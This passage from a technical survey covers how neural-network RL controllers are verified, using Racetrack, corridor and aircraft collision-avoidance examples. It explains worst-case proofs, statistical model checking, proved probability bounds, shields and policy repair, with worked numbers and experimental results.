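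Hosseini and colleagues verify systems with one or more such agents. They write properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express "always", "eventually" and "until" without a step limit. Their tool first calculates bounds for each step. If these are inconclusive, it builds an exact MILP problem and uses the bounds to remove as many yes-or-no variables as possible.

An example from their paper shows why bounds may not be enough. A network has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and a memory z that starts at 0:

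zₜ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁).

The first inner term is never larger than the second, so z always stays at 0. Interval bounds treat the two terms as independent, which allows the first to be 1 while the second is 0, so the upper bound on z grows by 1 in every step. The exact constraints preserve the relation between the two terms.

The researchers compared speeds on Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing with wind. The network had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, and the property limited the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The table gives the times for a limit of π/30, or 6 degrees.

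| Steps | Method from 2019 | Method from 2023 | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The 2023 method comes from *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023). Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement over it as about an order of magnitude for larger numbers of steps, but in their measurements the new method was only 1.3 to 4 times as fast from four steps onwards.

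Other experiments used teams of two and four agents that had to move to marked positions. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, which was at most nine.

### What a result means

A solution contains a start state, the outcome of every noisy choice and every state up to the crash. Engineers can replay it by running the real controller from that start state with the same noise. If the constraints match the program exactly, the replay ends in the same crash.

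The replay is worthwhile because solvers calculate with rounded numbers. By default, Gurobi, which both groups use, accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, so a reported crash may not be real. Rounding can also make a solver miss a solution.

If there is no solution, the system is safe for k steps, but it could still crash at step k + 1. In a finite system, checking a large enough k rules out later crashes too. The shortest route to a crash never visits a state twice, so it has fewer steps than the system has states. On the 3 × 3 lake, any hole the agent can reach is at most eight moves away, so the proof for ten steps shows that the agent never falls in. For Racetrack, this argument could require tens of thousands of steps.

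A *lasso* can disprove a property such as "the vehicle eventually reaches a goal". It is an execution that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, so it can repeat the same loop forever. In the corridor without noise, (6, 2), (7, 1), (7, 0), (7, 0) is a lasso. If the goal is in cell 8, these three steps prove that the vehicle may never arrive. If the agent has memory, the memory must also return to its earlier value.

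### Extending the proof by induction

One can use an inductive invariant to prove that a crash never happens. The solver searches for a state s that satisfies the invariant and has a successor s′ that does not. If no such pair exists, every step preserves the invariant. The query contains only one copy of the network, so for Racetrack it needs 128 or 192 neuron variables instead of thousands.

The difficulty is finding a suitable invariant. In the corridor without noise, "p ≤ 9" is true in every reachable state, but the check fails because the solver can choose the unreachable state (9, 2). Unlike a solution to the unrolled problem, the resulting crash is not a real one. The stronger statement

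p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9

excludes (9, 2) and passes the check. It means that a vehicle that keeps braking will stop before the wall.

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants automatically in two ways. The first collects all states reachable from the start set until no new ones appear, as enumeration does, but uses constraints to describe the sets of states. The second starts from every possible state and calculates where the system could be after t steps. If all those states are safe, and the first t steps from the real start set are also safe, the system is safe forever.

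They applied this to Cart Pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, and each check took less than 12 seconds. For a policy with one layer of 32 neurons, two of the four checks exceeded the 10,000-second limit. The motion involves trigonometric functions, which they replaced with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proof applies to the approximated motion.

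Zhou and Tripakis take an invariant from the user and automate the search for the bridge between network and environment. Their tool first calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the whole region that the invariant describes. If these bounds are too loose for a proof, it halves the region along each dimension and tries again on the parts.

In their maze, noise reduces each movement by up to half. The tool proved the invariant for all nine networks trained with this noise, in at most 5.2 seconds each. Without noise, it rejected the invariant for one of nine networks, after finding a part of the region from which every move leads out of it. That network may still be safe, because the safe area extends slightly beyond the region and the moving point may never enter the part where the check failed.

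## Estimating or bounding the probability of a crash

If any acceleration can fail, a worst-case analysis marks nearly every start cell of Racetrack as unsafe, whether the policy is good or bad. When the noise has known probabilities, engineers can calculate the exact probability of a crash by enumerating the states, provided they fit into memory. If they don't, engineers can estimate the probability by simulating the system and counting the crashes, or prove an upper bound on it.

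### Simulating with the network in control

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, combined trained networks with *statistical model checking*, an older technique that simulates a random system many times and reports how often a property holds. The technique needs a Markov chain, because a simulation cannot continue from a state where the action is still open. Many tools fill this gap by choosing actions at random. On Racetrack, Gros and colleagues report, this would give a probability below 0.1 of reaching the goal from anywhere except directly at the goal line. Their method calls the network instead:

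1. Place the vehicle in a start cell at speed 0.
2. Run the network on the current state to get an acceleration.
3. Draw a random number to decide whether the acceleration takes effect.
4. Move the vehicle and return to step 2, unless it has crashed, reached a goal or taken 10,000 steps.

The tool simulates the system many times and reports the share of runs that crashed. It doesn't store the states it has visited, so it needs no more memory for a large map than for a small one. It also treats the network as a black box, so it can handle any network it can run.

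In some systems, though not in Racetrack, the network may choose an action that is impossible in the current state. The tool then moves the run to a "stalled" state, so engineers can measure how often this happens.

The original tool needs a formal model written in JANI. PyDSMC (2025) applies the method to environments written for Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, so developers who have a simulator can use it without a formal model. The estimate then applies to the simulator, and mistakes in the simulator can make it wrong for the real system.

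### How many runs are enough

If k of n independent runs crash, the estimate of the true crash probability p is k/n. The Okamoto bound, one of the statistical methods in the tool, limits the chance that this estimate is off by m or more:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ m) ≤ 2 exp(−2nm²).

Papers usually write ε for the margin m, but that letter already stands for the threshold of network noise. Let δ be the accepted chance of a larger error, so that 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. The right side must then be at most δ:

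2 exp(−2nm²) ≤ δ,

2nm² ≥ ln(2/δ),

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2m²).

A margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires 18,445 runs, which is ln 40 (about 3.689) divided by 0.0002, rounded up. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to 26,492. Reducing the margin to 0.001 while keeping 95% confidence increases it a hundredfold, to about 1.84 million.

The formula is cautious because it holds for every crash probability p. Outcomes vary most when p is near 0.5 and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1, so tools that take this into account can often stop after fewer runs. Gros and colleagues used a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, and the number of runs differed from cell to cell.

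A margin of 0.01 is too wide for rare crashes. In the corridor with noise everywhere, if each action fails with probability 0.1, the exact crash probability is 0.0199. The guarantee allows any estimate between 0.0099 and 0.0299, so the error can be half the true value. If the failure probability is 0.01, the crash probability is 0.0002, and 18,445 runs contain fewer than four crashes on average. The guarantee then shows only that the crash probability is below about 0.01, which is 50 times the true value.

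For rare crashes, it makes more sense to set the margin of error as a share of the crash probability p. Under the standard normal approximation, estimating p to within 10% of its value at 95% confidence takes about 384(1 − p)/p runs.

| True crash probability | Average number of crashes in 18,445 runs | Runs needed for an error of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,223 | 384 |
| 0.1 | 1,845 | 3,500 |
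| 0.0199 | 367 | 19,000 |
| 0.0002 | 3.7 | 1.9 million |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 384 million |

If no run crashes, a different calculation gives a tighter limit. If p is the probability that a run crashes, the chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 18,445 runs without a crash, p is therefore at most about 0.00016, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a crash, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

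Gros and colleagues measured 1 to 4 milliseconds per network call. At 1 millisecond per call and 20 calls per run, 3 million runs take 17 hours on one processor core, and 3 billion take almost two years.

On a map, the confidence level applies to each start cell separately. The barto-big map has 549 start cells, so at 95% confidence, up to 27 estimates on average could be off by more than the margin. Dividing δ by 549 gives 95% confidence in all the estimates at once, but raises the number of runs per cell from 18,445 to just under 50,000.

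### Estimates for Racetrack

Gros and colleagues estimated the crash probability for every start cell on the same three maps that Christakis and colleagues used, usually at a noise level of 20%. With the best network for each map, it was mostly below 0.1 on barto-small, but above 0.5 on significant parts of barto-big and ring. It generally rose with distance from the goal. On barto-small, it was also relatively high in the left turn before the goal.

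The researchers then measured how likely the barto-big network was to reach the goal at a noise level of 50%, although it had trained at 20%. They also calculated the highest probability any policy could achieve, to find out how many of the failures were unavoidable. The network matched this optimum only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere. Even the optimal policy could not reach the goal with certainty, so requiring certainty at this noise level would be pointless.

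The estimates also revealed faults that did not show up in the average reward, the usual measure of training progress. On barto-big, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs. The overall probability of reaching the goal also improved, but in one area near the start it fell below 0.25.

On ring, the researchers compared a network trained only from the start line with one trained from starting points anywhere on the map. The first network found the goal by the bottom route, kept to that route, and never learned to drive in the top part of the map. Its training curve did not show this. Developers can use such maps to decide where a network needs more training.

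### What the estimates cost

Policies of middling quality need the most runs to test, because nearly all runs of a good or bad policy end the same way. Gros and colleagues found that the analysis took longest for half-trained networks. They also tested a hand-written policy that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. This policy needed more runs than the network because it drove more riskily and its results varied more.

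To test larger systems, they divided each cell of barto-big into up to 5 × 5 smaller ones. The number of runs per start cell hardly changed, but each run took more steps, so the time per start cell grew roughly in line with the size of the map. Analysing every start cell still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time.

Gros and colleagues report that the model has millions of states even at the smaller sizes, and almost 150 million at the largest. This is far more than the 222,750 combinations of position and velocity on the original barto-big map. The JANI model probably has extra states for the steps that trace a move and check for walls.

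On the original map, the researchers could probably have calculated the network's exact probabilities for all start cells on the same computer, instead of sampling. They calculated the optimal policy's probabilities with a model checker that needs the full MDP, and fixing the policy cannot add reachable states. Sampling is more useful on the larger maps, or when engineers need estimates for only a few start states.

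### Proving an upper bound

Simulation covers one start state at a time and always leaves some chance of a wrong answer. A tool can prove a bound for many start states at once by grouping states, as predicate abstraction does, and keeping the probabilities of the noise. The states in a group may behave differently, so the tool uses the behaviour most likely to lead to a crash. The highest crash probability in the resulting MDP is therefore an upper bound for the real system. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses this method for policies whose actions may fail, which is also the kind of noise in Racetrack.

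In the corridor, suppose noise can occur everywhere and each action fails with probability 0.1. If (8, 1) and (9, 1) form one group, the worst state in it is (9, 1), where a single failure causes a crash. The whole group therefore gets the value 0.1, although the true value for (8, 1) is 0.01. A vehicle at (7, 1) enters this group if braking fails, so its value rises from 0.001 to 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. The bound for the start state is

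0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.19 = 0.028.

Larger groups make the bound looser.

| Grouping | Bound on the crash probability from (6, 2) |
|---|---|
| Every state separate | 0.0199 (exact) |
| (8, 1) and (9, 1) together | 0.028 |
| All moving states with speed 1 together | 0.109 |
| Cells 6 to 9 together for each speed | 1 |

The last bound is 1 because the group for speed 2 contains (9, 2), where a crash is certain. All four bounds are correct, but a bound of 1 is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

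### Policies with varying probabilities

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to policies that choose their actions at random. Because the probability of an action can differ between states in the same group, they give each transition an interval of probabilities, which turns the MDP into an *interval MDP*.

Suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.9 in one state of a group and 0.8 in another. For the group, the probability of braking is between 0.8 and 0.9, and that of keeping the speed is between 0.1 and 0.2. If the crash probability is 0.01 after braking and 0.5 after keeping the speed, the worst case is

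0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.108.

The tool repeats this calculation for a fixed number of steps, always choosing the worst probabilities that lie in the intervals and add up to 1.

To find the intervals, the tool first uses a MILP solver to calculate the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action anywhere in the group. It then converts the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides the exponential of an action's score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible. If the score for braking is between 2 and 3, and the score for keeping the speed is between 0 and 1, the probability of braking is at most

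e³/(e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.95

and at least e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73. This keeps the exponential function out of the solver's constraints. However, the highest score for one action and the lowest for another may belong to different states, so the interval can be wider than necessary.

If an interval is wider than a chosen limit, the tool splits the group. It runs the network on 1,000 random states from the group and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. The groups can be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes.

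In one test case, a policy controls the acceleration of a car following another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy fails if its car passes the one in front. The table shows some of the bounds for seven steps, all for the same policy.

| Shape of groups | Widest interval allowed | New groups absorbed into older ones that contain them | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
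| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 min |

Since every bound is valid, the true probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times the true value. Absorbing a group into an older, larger one saves time, but the tool then treats each state in the smaller group as if it could behave like any state in the larger one. More flexible shapes did not always tighten the bound. Shapes chosen to follow the policy's decision boundaries gave a bound of 0.47, while octagons gave 0.078 under the same settings. Bacci and Parker suspect that the more flexible shapes produced large groups that eventually overlapped the unsafe region.

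In another test, a policy has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. For the larger set of start states, grouping states into rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure. Using octagons instead took about as long and showed that the policy never fails within the 20 steps. The 0.63 therefore came entirely from how the states were grouped, so a high bound alone is not a reason to reject a policy.

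The method is seriously limited in how many steps it can check. Within three hours, the tool could usually check no more than 20 for the ball, seven for the car and six for a policy that balances a pole. The method also gives no lower bound on the probability of failure.

### Collision avoidance in cells

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that two aircraft come within a near collision when one uses VerticalCAS, where a near collision means less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. In the paper's model, the pilot responds after one second and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The other aircraft chooses among three accelerations with equal probability. A worst-case analysis would probably fail to prove the system safe, because some unlikely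 sequence of accelerations can bring the aircraft together.

The researchers divide the possible altitudes, speeds and times into cells. For each cell c, a network verifier finds every action the network might choose somewhere in it. They then bound the probability P(c) of a near collision by

P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′),

where a is one of these actions and pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. The inner maximum covers all the cells c′ that outcome i can lead to from anywhere in c.

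Each maximum can make the bound too high. The outer one applies the worst action to the whole cell, even if the network chooses it only in one corner. The inner one assumes that the aircraft always ends up in the worst cell it could reach. In one of the paper's illustrations, the same outcome can lead to cells with values from 0.03 to 0.13, and the calculation uses 0.13.

To reduce the error from the outer maximum, Katz and colleagues split cells in which the network might choose more than one action. They first run the network on the corners of a cell. If the actions there differ, they know the cell needs splitting without calling the verifier. To reduce the error from the inner maximum, they split a cell if the values of its possible successors differ by more than a threshold.

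The table shows the effect in a simplified case where the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second. The bounds apply to encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

| Cells split because of | Number of cells | Time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 340,000 | 3 min | 1.0 |
| Different actions, and successors that differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 min | 0.372 |
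| Different actions, and successors that differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 min | 0.0305 |
| As above, with further splits where the choice of action matters most | 12 million | 106 min | 0.0268 |

In this case, nearly all the looseness in the bound came from the assumption about successors. Knowing exactly where the network changes its action was not enough for a useful bound.

For the full model, the bound was 0.0605, and the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound covers the worst starting position, in which both aircraft are descending fast, and uses a deliberately pessimistic pilot model, so it is not an estimate of the accident rate. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from various states. The simulated probabilities were lower but followed the same pattern, which suggests the bounds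 are fairly tight.

The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. VerticalCAS networks have only four inputs, but the method would not work for a policy that takes camera images.

### Adding probabilities to predicate abstraction

The methods by Bacci and Parker and by Katz and colleagues cover only a limited time. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes this limit. It extends policy predicate abstraction, which groups states by the conditions they satisfy and keeps only the moves the network makes. The extension also allows nondeterministic choices alongside probabilities, so a model can include brakes that fail with a known probability and a second vehicle whose behaviour is unknown.

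The user sets a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The tool calculates the highest probability of this in the grouped system. If it is within the limit, the policy meets the requirement. Otherwise the tool has to check whether the violation is real or a false alarm that calls for more predicates.

This check is harder than in the version without probabilities, where a single path to a crash is enough to refute safety. Suppose the limit for the corridor is 0.015, and each action fails with probability 0.1. From (6, 2), three sequences lead to a crash:

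- "fails, fails", with probability 0.01
- "fails, works, fails", with probability 0.009
- "works, fails, fails, fails", with probability 0.0009

No single path has a probability above the limit, but the first two together exceed it, with a probability of 0.019. The tool therefore collects paths, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds the limit. If each path has a probability of 0.0001, exceeding a limit of 0.2 takes more than 2,000 paths.

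Even if every path is possible, the total may cause a false alarm. Suppose one path with probability 0.1 leads to a crash only from start cell 5, and another with the same probability only from start cell 6. If both cells are in the same group, the tool may add the probabilities and get 0.2, although no real start state has a crash probability above 0.1. The tool then adds a predicate that separates the two cells.

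Vinzent and colleagues prove that this process, too, always ends with a correct answer. Repeating it with different limits also lets the tool tighten upper and lower bounds on the true probability. They tested this on 32 combinations of task and network from their earlier benchmarks, modified so that random events could cause failures. Racetrack was not among them. Each run again had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

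The tool finished 16 of the 32 runs, which means that it reduced the gap between the lower and upper bound to 0.05 or less. In ten of these, the policy was at least 95% likely to reach an unsafe state. The other six gave more informative results, such as these for networks that ignore costs:

| Task | Neurons per layer | Probability of reaching an unsafe state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
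| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4 hours |

Five of the unfinished runs had a gap of less than 0.3 between the lower and upper bounds. In ten, the tool established only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1. The runs failed to finish for different reasons. In eight of the 32 runs, the tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths. On Transport, it spent almost all of its violation-checking time on queries about the network. Policies that choose the highest-rated possible action were especially hard, and the tool ran out of time or memory on 9 of 13.

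Every lower bound was at least 0.1, so every policy in the experiments was quite dangerous. The results don't show whether the method could prove that a failure is rare, which is necessary to meet most safety requirements.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm solved any of the 32 cases. It solved one, in 180 seconds, while the new tool took less than 80. The comparison did not include COOL-MC, which calls the network directly and needs no translation.

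### Choosing between an estimate, a bound and a worst-case proof

If all reachable states fit into memory, enumeration makes the choice unnecessary, because it gives both the worst case and the exact probability. For larger systems, the following order avoids wasted work:

1. Simulate a few thousand runs from different start states. A single crash rules out a worst-case proof for that start set and noise. If the estimate is above the acceptable crash probability by more than the margin of error, the policy has to change, and there is no point in trying to prove a bound.
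2. If no run crashes, try a worst-case proof, which does not depend on how often actions fail.
3. If crashes are possible but the probabilities are known, compare the acceptable crash probability with the margin that simulation can reach in the available time. An estimate is enough if it stays below the acceptable value even after adding the margin, and if a small chance of error is tolerable.
4. If the acceptable probability is too small to measure, or the guarantee has to cover infinitely many start states, calculate a proved bound. Start with large groups and split them until the bound is low enough. If time runs out first, the question remains open.

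Suppose the corridor has a failure probability of 0.1 and the acceptable crash probability is 0.05. A worst-case proof is impossible, but 18,445 simulated runs will almost certainly show that the corridor meets the requirement, since its true crash probability is 0.0199. The bound of 0.109 from the larger groups is too loose to prove this, but the bound of 0.028 is tight enough. If the acceptable probability were 0.02, both bounds would be too high, and simulation would need a margin of 0.0001, which takes about 184 million runs. Enumeration would need only eight states to show that the corridor just meets this stricter requirement.

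## When the proof fails

A red start cell can be a real danger, which calls for a change to the system, or a false alarm, which calls for a more precise analysis of the same system. Engineers need to know which it is before they change anything.

### Finding out whether the crash is real

The quickest test is to look for a single run that crashes. Bounded model checking produces a complete crashing run, which engineers can replay in the controller. An abstract interpreter only reports that a crash may be possible, so engineers have to search for a crashing run by simulating the system from the red cell.

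A worst-case analysis counts every crash, however unlikely, so the simulation does not need realistic noise. In the corridor with noise everywhere, raising the probability that braking fails from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the share of runs that crash from one in 5,000 to 44%. The crashes are the same in both cases, and the specification allows all of them.

Once a crashing run is available, the following checks show what has to change:

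1. Replay the run in the deployed controller. If it does not crash there, the specification and the code differ.
2. Look at the noise in the run. If the crash needs failures that cannot happen in operation, the definition of the noise is too strict.
3. Check whether any policy could have avoided the crash. A vehicle at (9, 2) hits the wall whatever it does, so the only remedy is to remove this state from the start set.
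4. If another policy could have avoided the crash, repair the policy or the controller.

If many runs produce no crash, the failed proof is more likely to be a false alarm, but random runs can miss rare crashes. The next step is to make the analysis more precise, for example by splitting a set of states and analysing the parts separately. Marzari and colleagues describe this as a common remedy when the bounds on a network's outputs are too coarse. The analysis tool keeps dividing the input region until every part gives a clear result, although the number of parts can grow exponentially.

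A failed proof may also succeed with a different abstract domain or network analyser. Using boxes instead of intervals removes a false alarm in the corridor, and Eran proved crash avoidance for dozens of cells on the ring map that DeepSymbol had left unproved.

Enumerating the states reachable from the red cell shows whether the system is safe from there, provided the states fit in memory. On maps as small as those of Racetrack, engineers should try this first.

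### Better training

If the policy is at fault, the obvious repair is to train it better. Christakis and colleagues tested how much the network's quality affects the proof. On each of their three maps, they compared a good network, which collected over 70% of the highest achievable reward, with a moderate one (about 50%) and a poor one (about 30%). All the tests used environment noise with od = 3.

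The analysis proved fewer start cells safe for the moderate networks than for the good ones, and fewer still for the poor ones. The paper shows these results as coloured maps without counts.

Crash avoidance did not always follow this order. On barto-big, the poor network had more blue cells than the moderate one. Christakis and colleagues suspect that chance played a part, and that the training penalised crashes more than getting stuck. A network early in training may therefore have learned only to avoid crashes, for example by driving in circles, which is safe but earns little reward.

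A proof of crash avoidance may therefore no longer hold after further training, so engineers have to check both properties again for every new version of the network. The time this takes is hard to predict. On barto-small, checking took an average of 28 minutes per start cell for the moderate network and 15 for the good one, but there was no consistent pattern across the maps.

Ordinary training also spends much of its effort where the policy already does well. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) presents a method that directs it to weak regions. After every 10,000 training runs, the method uses statistical model checking to estimate how well the policy does from each start cell at rest. It converts the result to a value E between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) and gives the cell the weight

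1 − E + 0.2.

In one version of the method, this weight determines how often training starts in the cell. A cell with E = 0.3 has weight 0.9 and a cell with E = 0.9 has weight 0.3, so training starts three times as often in the weaker cell. The constant 0.2 keeps even perfect cells in the training, so the network doesn't forget what it has learned there. The other version stores past moves and has the network learn more often from those that began in weak cells, without changing how often training starts in each cell.

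The researchers tested both versions on three Racetrack maps, with 110,000 training runs for each network. Accelerations had a 50% chance of failing on barto-big and on a map called River, and a 10% chance on a map of narrow paths called Maze. Compared with standard deep Q-learning, the method raised the average reward only slightly, but it reduced the variance of the reward between start cells by up to about 40%. This reduction was clearest on Maze, where the standard networks did badly in dead ends that require the vehicle to move away from the goal first.

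E can also measure the probability of reaching the goal. Training for this directly is difficult because the network receives no signal until a run ends. When E measured this probability, the average rose on Maze and River but not on barto-big, which has a simpler layout.

The other test environment was a MiniGrid map on which six obstacles move at random. Networks trained there for 40,000 runs also became more likely to reach the goal, especially from narrow passages and distant cells. With a more advanced form of Q-learning, the version that learns more often from stored moves did significantly better over the whole grid, while the version that changes the start cells did slightly worse. In the difficult regions, learning more often from stored moves again brought the largest gain. The researchers trained each network several times and reported the best result, so a network trained only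 once may do worse.

These figures are statistical estimates, and a lower crash probability does not turn a red cell green. If accelerations can fail anywhere, training can only make crashes rarer. Training can make a cell provably safe if noise stops near obstacles, but random training runs seldom contain the worst sequence of failures. The method can use any measure of performance, so in principle a verifier's result could replace the estimate. With the combined analysis, however, each evaluation of barto-small would take over an hour on 48 processor cores.

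Developers can get guidance with less computation from a tool that finds the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. On VCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact calculation took 6,352 seconds, while three approximate tools found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 13 seconds. Developers can collect more training data in such regions, although some of the inputs may belong to states the system never reaches.

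### Looking ahead before each move

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add a guard to the controller. In some versions of the Racetrack program, the controller calls the network one or three more times before it applies an acceleration, and simulates where the chosen accelerations would take the vehicle. If the simulation ends in a crash, the controller reverses the current acceleration.

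The corridor policy whose only defect is that it accelerates at (4, 2) takes the vehicle through (7, 3) and (9, 2) into the wall. With three extra calls, the controller detects the coming crash when the vehicle is at (4, 2) and brakes instead, so the vehicle stops in cell 5. With one extra call, it simulates only two moves from (4, 2) and finds no crash. It detects the crash only at (7, 3), where no action can prevent it, and makes the outcome worse by accelerating where the policy would have braked.

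The rule can also fail when the policy chooses an acceleration of zero, because reversing zero changes nothing. A policy that keeps its speed until cell 9 crashes from (7, 2) even if the controller predicts the crash. The controller also doesn't check whether the reversed action is safe.

Noise weakens the guard further. The simulation assumes that the accelerations the policy chooses never fail. In the corridor with od = 1, the braking policy always appears safe, so the guard never acts, but two failures in a row still take the vehicle into the wall.

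Christakis and colleagues tested the lookahead on barto-small with od = 3. They used the moderate network because a good one would benefit less.

| Extra network calls per move | Average time per start cell | Share spent on the network | Time spent on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 min | 45% | 15 min |
| 1 | 72 min | 15% | 62 min |
| 3 | 107 min | 11% | 95 min |

Nearly all the extra time went into analysing the controller. The network analyser took 11 to 12 minutes in each case, although the program calls the network more often with lookahead.

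With lookahead, the analysis proved some cells safe that it could not prove safe without it. But with three extra calls, it failed to prove the safety of a few cells that it had proved safe with one. Christakis and colleagues attribute these losses to the program being more complex, which makes the analysis less precise. Another possible cause is that the longer lookahead reverses more actions and some of the reversals lead to real crashes. Enumerating those cells would show which explanation is right.

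### Shields

A *shield* is a guard that permits only actions from which the system can stay safe. Unlike the lookahead, a typical shield does not predict what the policy will do. Engineers calculate it in advance from a model of the map and the noise:

1. Start with all states that are not crashes.
2. Remove every state in which each action has at least one outcome that is a crash or a removed state.
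3. Repeat step 2 until no more states disappear.

In each remaining state, the shield permits the actions whose outcomes all stay within the remaining states. If the policy chooses any other action, the controller takes the highest-rated permitted action instead.

The corridor shows how strongly the result depends on the noise. The table lists the states that remain, with position p and speed v.

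| Noise | Safe states | Is the start state (6, 2) safe? |
|---|---|---|
| None | all with p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9 | Yes |
| od = 2 | speeds 0 and 1 in every cell, speed 2 in even cells | Yes |
| od = 1 | speeds 0 and 1 in every cell | No |
| Everywhere | speed 0 only | No |

Without noise, the shield prevents both crashes that the lookahead can miss. At (4, 2) it blocks acceleration, which would lead to the unsafe state (7, 3). At (7, 2) it blocks staying at the same speed, which would lead to the unsafe state (9, 2), so the vehicle has to brake.

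With od = 2, a vehicle at speed 2 is safe only in even cells, because if its brakes keep failing, it lands in cell 8, where braking always works. From an odd cell it lands in cell 9, which is too late. With od = 1, no shield can protect a vehicle that starts at (6, 2), so engineers have to lower the start speed to 1. With noise everywhere, the shield never lets the vehicle leave its start cell.

A shield that allows a small risk avoids such extreme results. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that generates a probabilistic model from a grid environment and calculates the risk of every action in every state. In one test, an agent must cross a slippery cliff without ending up in lava, and the researchers set risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. In another, where an opponent can catch the agent, they allow no risk and assume the opponent makes the moves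 that are worst for the agent.

Even when the risk of each action is limited, the risk over a whole run can be high. A policy with a 1% chance of crashing at each of 50 steps crashes in about 40% of runs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore limits the probability that a run violates the safety requirement, and proves that its shield permits exactly the policies that stay within this limit.

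With a correct shield, even an untrained network could not cause a crash. The proof now has to show that the calculation is correct, that the model includes every effect the map and the noise can have, and that the controller consults the shield before every move. Marzari and colleagues write that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". They add that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly on small systems with discrete states.

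The size limit arises because a shield has to consider every action in every state, not just the actions the trained policy chooses. Barto-small has at most 56,700 × 9, or about 510,000, state-action pairs, which is easy to handle. But in the collision avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, Storm could check the trained policy but ran out of memory on the full model, which a shield needs.

A shield that prevents crashes does not ensure that the vehicle reaches its goal. If the network keeps choosing an action that the shield blocks, the vehicle may brake to a stop and stay there. Proving that the vehicle reaches its goal still requires analyzing the network and the shield together.

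The choice among permitted actions therefore matters. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that many shields pick a safe action at random or switch to a fixed backup controller. Their shield simulates safe moves ahead and picks an action that also leads towards the goal. On grid maps, looking a few moves ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path. A short simulation is less dangerous here than in the Racetrack controller, because the shield uses it only to choose among actions already known to be safe.

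Other recent shields need less knowledge of the environment, but their guarantees are weaker. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a model estimated during training, so the shield is only as good as the current estimate. *ProSh* (2025) uses a second learned function to estimate the risk of actions, so its guarantee depends on that function's accuracy. Its theory mainly covers environments without noise.

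### Replacing the network with a program

If the network is too complex to verify, a simpler program may be able to do its job. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) search for such a program automatically in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. Their test systems, such as a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, have continuous states and actions.

The user first chooses a form for the program. For the pendulum, with angle η and angular velocity ω, it is θ₁η + θ₂ω, where θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown numbers. The tool runs the program, compares its actions with the network's in the same states, and adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ to bring the two sets of actions closer together. It heavily penalises programs that reach an unsafe state. In one example the result was −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum back towards the upright position.

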